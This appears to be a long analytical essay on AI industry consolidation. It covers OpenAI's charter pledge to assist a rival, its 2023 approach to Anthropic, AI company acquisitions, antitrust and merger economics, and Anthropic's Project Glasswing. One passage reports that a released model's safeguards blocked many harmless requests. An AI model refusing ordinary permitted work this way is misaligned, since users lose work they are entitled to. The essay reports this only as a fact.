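A merger would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit has strong financial reasons to refuse. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI stopped competing, the nonprofit would lose much of the money it plans to give away. Almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

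Investors could also resist by voting out directors. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove directors against its wishes. Directors who invoked the clause would have some protection as long as the nonprofit supported them and kept its stake.

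### The 2026 argument over the trigger

In March 2026 OpenAI faced a public argument that the trigger for its promise to assist a rival had already been met. That required a sufficiently careful rival to be ahead of OpenAI and more likely than not to build AGI by early 2028. Anthropic was at least a plausible candidate. A comparison of OpenAI's old and new principles on index.vn reports that private trading in Anthropic's shares that April valued it at around $1 trillion, ahead of OpenAI in the mid-$800 billions. But these valuations reflected expected profits, which are poor evidence of how close a company is to AGI.

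OpenAI can easily reply that it will reach AGI first, based on the same short forecasts that seem to activate the clause. Later in 2026, as Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would reach what he considers AGI, at least internally, before the year was out. If he is right, a rival has very little time to get there first. The charter doesn't provide for an outside judge who could test OpenAI's claim.

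On 26 April Altman published new principles for OpenAI, which didn't mention stepping aside. The comparison on index.vn found that the 2018 charter used the term AGI twelve times and the new document used it twice. The new document also replaced many of OpenAI's own commitments with suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

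That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI didn't withdraw the charter. The copy of the *OpenAI Charter* in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, dates from 8 April, before the new principles. But OpenAI's own page had the same clause, word for word, on 16 August. The wording also matches what index.vn quotes from the 2018 version. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that the clause was still on the website.

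The group also found little public sign of how OpenAI regards the commitment. It asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report, due around the end of October, whether the company still stands by the clause and what it has done to prepare. Insiders quoted in the *New Yorker* investigation said the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

Altman had given one possible reason for the change earlier in April. He wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. He may not have had the clause in mind, but his argument is a serious objection to it. If OpenAI closed its project and gave its resources to the leader, the leader would be closer to controlling AGI alone. This is also in tension with the charter's own promise to avoid concentrating power unduly.

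Sharing broadly is also dangerous if it lets more groups build or modify powerful systems, because more systems could then fail. A better compromise might be for OpenAI to assist a rival in return for some say over the finished system, as in the shared control Critch and Krueger proposed. The clause would allow this, because it leaves the terms of assistance to negotiation.

### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

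OpenAI had already considered joining a rival once, for reasons largely unrelated to the trigger for its promise to assist one. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies. He declined both proposals. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

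The merger proposal seems to have been partly a way to recruit Amodei. In *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, Palazzolo cites a person with direct knowledge who described it as part of the board's effort to persuade him to take the job. Amodei quickly declined because of his position at Anthropic. Palazzolo could not establish whether the proposal led to any serious discussion.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a board member, later gave a different impression in a sworn deposition, which became public about two years after the crisis. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. The deal could have put Amodei in charge of the company he and his sister Daniela had left in 2020.

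According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said Helen Toner, another director, had suggested the merger. He also said other directors were much more supportive of it. Toner publicly disputed his account soon after the deposition came out.

It therefore remains unclear who first proposed the merger. The accounts of Anthropic's reaction are easier to reconcile. Amodei could have refused the job at once while he or his colleagues considered a merger, or initial interest could have faded as the difficulties became clear. Sutskever spoke under oath, which is a reason to take him seriously, but he was recalling a chaotic few days long after the fact and describing how people at another company felt. The sources in 2023 spoke within days of the events, but anonymously. All the accounts agree that a merger was raised and did not happen.

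The public accounts don't include what each company's investors would have received or what would have happened to either company's training runs. Without the second detail, nobody can say how much danger the merger would have removed. A single management team could have slowed both projects, which is Karnofsky's main argument for mergers, or combined their researchers and computers to go faster.

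Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles" for the failure. The Marketing AI Institute suggests that these probably involved the companies' complicated agreements with their investors. This is a plausible guess. If Microsoft still had the veto that Amodei described, it could have blocked the merger by itself.

Another obstacle was that most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, who returned within days. If the merger had gone ahead, Anthropic might have gained a company without most of its researchers, who could have rebuilt the project at Microsoft, leaving the number of dangerous developers unchanged.

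During the crisis, Toner remarked that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. A forum discussion, *OpenAI leaks confirm the story*, connects this remark with the charter. The logic holds, because if the mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, it can succeed without OpenAI. But a merger also needed the cooperation of employees and investors, most of whom wanted the company to continue under Altman.

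The approach to Anthropic also differed from what the clause describes. OpenAI was widely seen as the leader in 2023, so the clause would have applied only if a smaller rival was close to AGI. Instead, OpenAI's board offered the company to Anthropic's head while the board's own authority was collapsing. The board had a few days to arrange a deal that investors would have had to accept and regulators might have had to review. A trigger two years before AGI would allow much more time, if OpenAI and its likely partners had already agreed on who decides when it has been met.

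## Buying AI companies: DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and Manus

The AI companies that attract buyers are usually doing well, unlike OpenAI in November 2023, and the buyers mostly want their researchers and technology. None of the buyers in the best-known deals set out to close a dangerous project. The deals still give some idea of how willing founders are to sell and how soon new competitors appear after a sale.

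### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Three technologists founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build the world's first AGI. Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million, according to *Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024). DeepMind had no product at the time and was best known for an AI that had taught itself to play seven Atari games, a few of them better than human experts.

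Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, tried to put together a bid to compete with Google's, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). He told Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, that Google's co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI.

DeepMind's founders accepted Google's offer, but the sale didn't slow their work. Google gave them money and computers, and later merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain, to form the group that now builds the Gemini models. A leading AI developer that bought a rival for safety reasons would have to use it quite differently.

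The purchase may also have helped to create a new competitor. Buntz (2026) writes in *From DeepMind to Colossus* that Musk lost his view of what he considered the world's most dangerous AI research, and that he helped to launch OpenAI the following year as a counterweight. Court-released emails support part of this account. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). In February 2016, a couple of months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show*, 2024).

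Musk gave a more personal explanation when he testified against OpenAI in April 2026. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. He wanted an open-source nonprofit, which he saw as the opposite of Google. He also told the court that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

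The emails are better evidence than the testimony, because Musk and Altman wrote them before they fell out, whereas by 2026 Musk was trying to persuade a jury that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. The emails show a fear of Google's dominance, and Google's purchase of DeepMind was only one source of that fear, because Google already had a strong AI team of its own. Musk might also have feared DeepMind if it had stayed independent, since he complained in 2016 about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The purchase probably made OpenAI's founding more likely, but OpenAI could well have been founded without it.

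Google also failed to keep Ilya Sutskever, who had joined in 2013 when it bought DNNresearch, the three-person company he co-founded. Two years later Musk recruited him to OpenAI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a warning from Altman that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it", but any offers DeepMind made did not work.

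OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic, and then Sutskever, who started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Musk founded xAI in 2023. The number of serious developers rose after Google bought DeepMind, the most prominent independent one, though the purchase can hardly have caused all of the increase.

The wider market looks similar. Corrigan and colleagues counted 2,010 purchases of AI companies between 2014 and 2023 in deals with an American buyer or seller. There were 1,446 buyers, 82% of whom made only one such purchase. Apple made the most, with 28. The number of new American AI companies formed each year rose by 75% between 2014 and 2017, stayed near that level, and then jumped in 2023. A decade of purchases therefore didn't use up the supply of AI companies, but few of these companies were trying to build AGI, and the figures don't show whether the purchases encouraged anyone to found one.

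### Musk's bid for OpenAI, and what a rival costs now

Musk later tried to gain control of OpenAI, which he had helped to start. In 2018 he proposed merging OpenAI with his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

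Musk's bid may have been partly a legal tactic. OpenAI's planned restructuring would have required it to compensate its nonprofit for giving up control, so a high outside offer made the plan more expensive. His lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI remained a charity.

Altman said in an interview that Musk was probably just trying to slow OpenAI down. A leading developer worried about safety would have the same aim in buying a rival. If the developer admitted this, founders who want to build AGI would have a reason to refuse at any price, but if it hid its aim, the researchers might leave when they found out.

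Prices have also risen. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported a first-day value of roughly $1.75 trillion, about 2,700 times what Google paid for DeepMind. Hardly any company could pay that much in cash. If a buyer worth $4 trillion paid in its own shares, at 30% above Anthropic's market price, Anthropic's shareholders would own about 36% of the combined company. That would be closer to a merger of near-equals than a buyout.

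A leader with the only aligned AGI might be worth far more than $4 trillion, and its rivals' shares might fall once investors decided the rivals had lost. Buying them would then be much easier, but the leader, like Magma, would first have to reveal its lead.

### Safe Superintelligence refuses Meta

Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), plans only one product, a safe superintelligence. He founded it with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). By April 2025 it had raised money at a valuation of $32 billion, or well over $1 billion for each of its roughly two dozen employees.

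Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever rejected Meta's bid for his $32B startup* reports that Sutskever refused and that Meta then hired Gross, SSI's chief executive. eWeek, citing CNBC's sources, says Mark Zuckerberg approached Gross only after Sutskever had declined both to sell SSI and to join Meta himself.

Sutskever took over as chief executive. In a July 2025 message to staff and investors (Safe Superintelligence, 2025), he acknowledged buyers' interest and said, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

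SSI now has far more money than when Meta approached it. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake and agreed to supply systems that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites a reported investment of about $5 billion and says SSI plans to reach that increase within a year. By August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was speculating that its first product was near.

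Nvidia's involvement is a problem for any leader that hopes to isolate holdouts. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and benefits commercially from having many of them. It has made a similar investment in Thinking Machines Lab, run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Karnofsky hoped that chip suppliers would favour cautious companies. They may, but they can also finance whichever company the leader fails to buy.

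SSI also presents itself as the careful alternative. Its founders may well believe that the world is safer if they stay independent, and a leader can't change that belief by raising its bid. In Karnofsky's scenario, the good actors recognise each other, but Sutskever evidently did not see Meta as a good actor, and he might not see a safety-minded leader as one either.

### Reverse acqui-hires

In an ordinary acqui-hire, a company buys a startup mainly to get its employees. In a reverse acqui-hire, it hires the startup's key people and licenses the technology without buying the startup. Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, dates the trend to 2024 and argues that companies do this mainly to avoid the antitrust scrutiny that a merger would receive. Meta's hiring of Gross doesn't quite fit the definition, because there is no sign that Meta licensed SSI's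 technology.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 is a clearer case. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, and hired most of its staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Inflection survived under new management and turned to selling AI products to businesses. Later that year its new chief executive said it would no longer compete to build the most advanced models.

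That outcome is close to what a worried leader would want, but Inflection chose it, and a deal of this type doesn't force the remaining company to do the same. The startup usually keeps a copy of everything it licensed. With the buyer's money, it can hire new researchers and, if it still has the computers, continue to train models. It can also sell itself to someone else. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hire its leaders, and within days another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

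Some deals combine a partial purchase with hiring. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its superintelligence work. Google had been Scale's largest customer. Siegel Singh notes that both Google and OpenAI stopped buying data from Scale because they feared that Meta would learn their secrets. If a leading AI developer bought an independent company that tests everyone's models for dangerous behaviour, its rivals might stop submitting their models for the same reason.

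Siegel Singh objects that these deals enrich founders and investors while leaving ordinary employees with little. She expects this to make talented people less willing to join startups, which she considers a loss to innovation. A leader trying to limit the number of dangerous projects would benefit from that reluctance, but only slightly, because the deals still reward founders well for starting companies.

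### China reverses the sale of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. It built them largely on other companies' models, so it wasn't close to building AGI. Its founders developed the product in Beijing and Wuhan, then moved the company to Singapore. Its sale tested whether an American developer can buy an AI company with Chinese roots.

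Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) confirms that the deal was completed that month. The founders were willing, and Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, publicly welcomed the deal. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would examine the sale. In March the authorities barred Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

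On 27 April China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission's one-line statement didn't name Meta. The commission gave no reasons, but most observers assumed it wanted to keep advanced technology in China. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a specific legal entity. The firm concludes that a Chinese company can't avoid review by moving its headquarters if its founders, core technology or research remain connected to the mainland.

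Meta had owned Manus for about four months, and the two companies had to be separated, although TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) calls the deal a proposed acquisition that fell through. Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus deleted the data that affected users had generated since the day of the announcement, unless they backed it up first. By early September its founders were running it as an independent company again.

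Who paid, and how much, is less certain. Stan wrote that the founders were seeking $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion.

Manus is larger than it was before its sale to Meta. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, reports that the company raised more than US$500 million in October. Its annualised revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June. It was also considering reorganising as a joint venture incorporated in China, which would make it harder for an American company to buy.

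Manus accepted Meta's offer, but the Chinese government blocked the deal. Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to the Chinese company Alibaba, said that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. If Beijing won't let an American company own a maker of AI agents, it is very unlikely to let one own a developer close to AGI. The United States would presumably block a Chinese bid for Anthropic too. A leader that wants to win over developers in the other country will need to offer something other than a buyout.

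### Permission to merge

A purchase within one country can fail for similar reasons. In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The parties to a large deal must also notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. If officials ask for more information, the review can last most of a year, which may be longer than American developers' lead over foreign ones.

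Safety is a weak argument in antitrust cases. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an anticompetitive merger is illegal even if it might be judged beneficial on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". A leading AI developer that said its purchase of a rival would prevent human extinction would be asking a court for that kind of reckoning. Officials could decline to sue, and Congress could pass an exemption, but a company can't count on either.

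Antitrust review is also strictest for purchases of the most important rivals. A leader could probably buy a small startup easily, but buying the second-largest AGI developer would be one of the clearest possible cases of lost competition. A merger with a company in another industry is easier, but it leaves the number of AI developers unchanged. In February 2026, for example, Musk merged xAI with his rocket company, SpaceX. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) values the combined company at $1.25 trillion and presents the merger as a way to strengthen his AI work.

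Reverse acqui-hires avoid some of this, but may not for much longer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger it could review, and then cleared it. The US Federal Trade Commission has announced an investigation into the practice. Governments also review deals for national security. Corrigan and colleagues note that British officials increased their scrutiny after concluding that the sale of DeepMind might have set back Britain's AI industry.

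### Why the last seller asks for more

Even if the law allowed every purchase, buying some rivals would make the others more valuable. *Losses from Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) shows this with a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce.

In a model with three equal firms and no costs, the price is 1 minus total output. If the other firms together produce Y, a firm that produces q earns q(1 − Y − q), which is highest when q is (1 − Y)/2. When n firms all do this, each produces 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)².

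| Firms in the market | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If two of the three merge, they earn 1/9 together, less than the combined 1/8 they earned separately. They cut their output to raise the price, and the third firm responds by producing more, which raises its profit from 1/16 to 1/9.

Suppose one firm tries to buy both of the others. Each seller knows that if it refuses while the other sells, it will earn 1/9 as one of two remaining firms, so each demands at least 1/9. The buyer pays 2/9 for a monopoly worth 1/4 and keeps 1/36, less than half the 1/16 it earned before the purchases.

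The same arithmetic applies to a leader with ten later developers. With eleven equal firms, each earns 1/144. If the leader buys eight, three firms remain and each earns 1/16, which is what the leader and the eight earned in total before the purchase. The leader therefore has no extra profit to pay the sellers a premium. Each of the two holdouts now earns nine times as much as before, and will presumably spend some of that money on building more powerful AI.

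Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, modelled an industry in which owners bid for each other's firms and set their own asking prices. They found that buying up the whole industry is feasible only when it starts with few firms, because each owner wants to keep their own firm while the others sell.

The model probably understates how profitable AI mergers would be. In it, a merged company is no more productive than a single firm outside the merger, but a developer that buys a rival also gets its chips and researchers. Mergers are more often profitable in later models with more realistic costs or with firms that compete on price. In the price models, though, firms outside the merger still tend to gain more than the firms that merge.

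A buyer could also offer to buy both rivals only if both accept. A seller who refuses would remain in a market of three firms and earn 1/16, so it should accept anything higher. The buyer would pay little more than 1/8 in total and keep nearly 1/8, about double its earlier profit. This works only if sellers believe one refusal will end both deals, and the offer can't include a developer that doesn't exist yet.

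### A buyer who fears catastrophe

A leader may want to buy its rivals even at a loss, because it also values survival. To model this, suppose each rival's project has an independent probability c of causing a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's profits, while the leader's own AI is safe. If the leader buys nobody, its expected profit is (1 − c)²/16.

If the sellers don't believe in the danger, they still demand 1/9 each, which leaves the leader with 1/36. For a leader that cares only about profit, the deal becomes worthwhile when c reaches 1/3. If the sellers believe in the danger, a holdout expects only (1 − c)/9, so it will accept that much, and the deal becomes worthwhile once c is slightly above 10%. Convincing rivals that their own projects are dangerous therefore makes them much cheaper to buy, as it did with stakes in Magma.

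A leader that cares about human lives as well as profit would gain from buying at much lower levels of risk. Unfortunately, the sellers can see that too. Suppose the leader has already bought one rival and values avoiding a catastrophe at 10, which is 40 times the monopoly profit. If the last rival has a 10% chance of causing one, the leader would pay up to 1.15 for it, more than ten times what that rival could earn by competing. At 20%, the leader would pay up to about 2.16.

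So a rival can raise its price by becoming more dangerous, or by appearing to. The leader's fear also makes an all-or-nothing offer less believable, since a frightened leader would still want to buy one rival if the other refused. The leader might do better to hide its fear, but that would make it harder to persuade its rivals that the danger is real.

Two things limit this kind of extortion. Sellers would also die in a catastrophe, so their threat to continue is believable mainly if they doubt the danger. And if they openly threatened the world for money, governments would probably send in the police or an army before anyone paid. A founder who sincerely thinks the risk is small and asks for a high price is much harder to deal with. Having fewer developers may also make the race less hurried, which would add to the value of each purchase.

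### Founding a company in order to sell it

High buyout prices attract new firms. In Eric Rasmusen's *Entry for Buyout* (1988), a firm expects the incumbent to buy it, so it enters a market that it couldn't profitably stay in.

In the model above, a monopolist earns 1/4. If a second firm enters and stays, each earns 1/9, so nobody should enter if starting a firm costs more than that. But a buyout would raise their joint profit from 2/9 to 1/4. If they split the gain equally, the newcomer receives 1/8. Anyone who can start a firm for less than 1/8 therefore has a reason to do so, even if the firm would lose money if it stayed independent.

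The incumbent agrees because keeping 1/8 is better than earning 1/9. Then a second newcomer arrives and collects another 1/8, which uses up the rest of the monopoly profit. Each purchase made sense at the time. If the incumbent could have credibly promised never to buy anyone, newcomers with costs above 1/9 would have stayed away. A leader who fears the next dangerous project can't plausibly make that promise.

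John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil is the best-known historical test of buying out rivals. In early 1872 it bought most of its competitors in Cleveland within a few months. By about 1880, after many more purchases, it controlled around 90% of American oil refining. John McGee argued in *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) that it achieved this mainly by buying rivals on acceptable terms rather than by selling at a loss to ruin them.

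Some refiners exploited the policy by selling to Standard, then breaking their promises to stay out of the business and opening new plants. Others built refineries largely in the hope of selling them. This cost Standard money, but it still dominated the industry for decades, partly because it received secret discounts from railroads and later controlled many of the pipelines. A refiner that refused to sell therefore often had poor prospects, which kept asking prices down. An AI leader would need similar control over something every developer requires, such as advanced chips.

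Standard Oil's share had fallen to roughly two thirds by the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Companies that entered the industry in order to be bought out were only a minor cause. Oil discoveries in places such as Texas allowed large new companies to grow outside its control. Even at Standard's peak, other companies held about a tenth of the industry. A 90% share can be plenty for a monopolist, but if one unsafe AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, an AI developer with that share may still fail to prevent one.

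It isn't clear that anyone has founded an AGI company in order to sell it. SSI turned down a chance to be bought, and training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars, a lot to gamble on a buyout. Founding a company to sell it would be more tempting if open-weight models let newcomers build something dangerous cheaply. A leading developer could discourage this by paying only for rivals that existed before a certain date, but it might regret that rule if a dangerous rival appeared later.

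### Researchers who start again

A buyer that acquires an AI company's chips and model parameters still doesn't own what its researchers know. Most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The main exception is for owners who sell their business, who can agree not to start a similar one for a time within a limited area. A full purchase can therefore stop founders from competing, which a reverse acqui-hire usually can't do. Ordinary employees remain free to leave in both cases.

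If the leader closes the project, employees who joined to build AGI will have little reason to stay. If twenty of them could lead a new laboratory, and each has an independent 5% chance of founding one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Shares that they receive only if they stay for several years would lower that chance, and so would interesting work on the leader's own system. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction, and money is less likely to keep people who leave for that reason.

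New laboratories need computers as well as researchers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from the merged SpaceX and xAI. Buntz recalls that Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier. The deal gave a competitor the use of chips that xAI had assembled for itself, without a merger. But it did little to restrain Musk's own AI work, because SpaceX was renting out capacity it didn't need.

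## Access to a stronger model: Anthropic's Project Glasswing

A rival that refuses to sell may still want to use an AI better than its own. The nearest real case of a leader sharing such an AI is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, also found it a step up from earlier models. Rather than release the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including some competitors, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

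### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Google's Gemini models are among the most capable in the world, and Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia train models too. The list doesn't include OpenAI, Meta, Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

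The partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and they would share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Partners could also use the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these three competitors of Anthropic were both using its product and selling it.

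The published terms don't require any partner to slow down or stop its own AI development. Anthropic said it worried that these abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Glasswing therefore resembles the part of Karnofsky's plan in which Magma makes the world harder to attack. It may lower the chance that a failed or hostile system does great damage, but it doesn't change the number of developers.

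In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, provided they met its security requirements. In October it moved the members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from any security team. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two thirds less than the original model cost.

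### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had survived for 27 years. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Repairs have been much slower, at least in public. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws that its models find in open-source software. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to the projects' maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that in two months Anthropic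 had recorded almost 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes. Patrick Garrity, who did the count, thinks this looks like a staggering failure.

That verdict on Glasswing is too harsh, because the ledger misses much of the project's work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The ledger also seems out of date. Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. By 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) was reporting 629 patched findings.

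Outside reviewers confirmed as real 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). More than 31,000 other candidates had not been reviewed by anyone outside the company. A real bug also isn't always a security problem. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't security flaws and rated six others as minor. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company doesn't have enough people to check what its models find.

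The backlog is a problem for any plan that relies on defenders having better AI. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else would get to them first, and an attacker with a similar model could do the same. So far attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws he traced. Most of the flaws may be of little use to them, as Garrity suspects, or the patches may have arrived in time.

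### Competitors kept building

OpenAI wasn't among the named partners, but by 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, AISI had found its GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and anyone could already use it (Willison, 2026, *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*). The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and that it slightly outperformed Mythos Preview on separate expert-level tasks. In June Anthropic still expected "many other AI companies" to need 6 to 12 months to catch up.

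At least two partners also kept developing their own models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call it the closest Google has come to the frontier since February. On 1 December, Amazon released the weights (trained parameters) of its Ergo model for anyone to download.

These releases don't prove that access had no effect, because either company might have spent even more on AI without it. But Google and Amazon still built their own models, even though they could use Anthropic's best model and had invested billions of dollars in the company. An offer meant to stop them would have to include a condition that Glasswing didn't have.

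### When access could replace a rival's own project

Suppose the leader did add that condition, and offered a rival the aligned AI if it stopped training its own. The rival would first want to know whether the AI was good enough. But the leader may restrict what it shares to prevent dangerous uses, as Anthropic later did. In June 2026 it released one model under two names. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Everyone else could use Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked many harmless requests along with dangerous ones. A rival offered only a restricted version like Fable 5 would have a reason to keep working on a model without those limits.

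The price also has to leave the rival room for profit. A rival that sells AI to the public can't survive by reselling the leader's system if its customers can buy it from the leader for less. The leader might have to give the rival a discount or stay out of some markets. The rival would also compete against cheap alternatives. In October the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites an independent index on which it scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

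The rival also has to consider the risk of losing access. Suppose its own project costs $10 billion a year and equally good access costs $4 billion, so access saves it $6 billion a year. Suppose also that if the leader withdrew access after the rival had disbanded its team, the rival would lose $40 billion while it rebuilt. Giving up the project is then worthwhile only if the rival thinks the yearly chance of withdrawal is below 6/40, or 15%.

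The rival could also keep a small team in reserve. If this costs $3 billion a year and reduces the loss from withdrawal to $10 billion, it is the best choice when the chance of withdrawal is between 10% and 30%. Above 30%, keeping the whole project is better. These numbers are invented, but the middle case seems quite likely in practice. The rival would shrink its project without ending it, and could expand it again if relations got worse.

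Once the rival depends on the leader's model and has no team of its own, the leader may also be tempted to raise the price, and can raise it almost to the cost of rebuilding a team. Countries that import nuclear fuel have a similar worry about their suppliers. A long contract would help, but the surest protection would be a copy of the model on the rival's own computers. The rival could then modify the model, and the leader couldn't withdraw it if the rival misused it. The leader would give up much of the control that made access safer than publishing the model.

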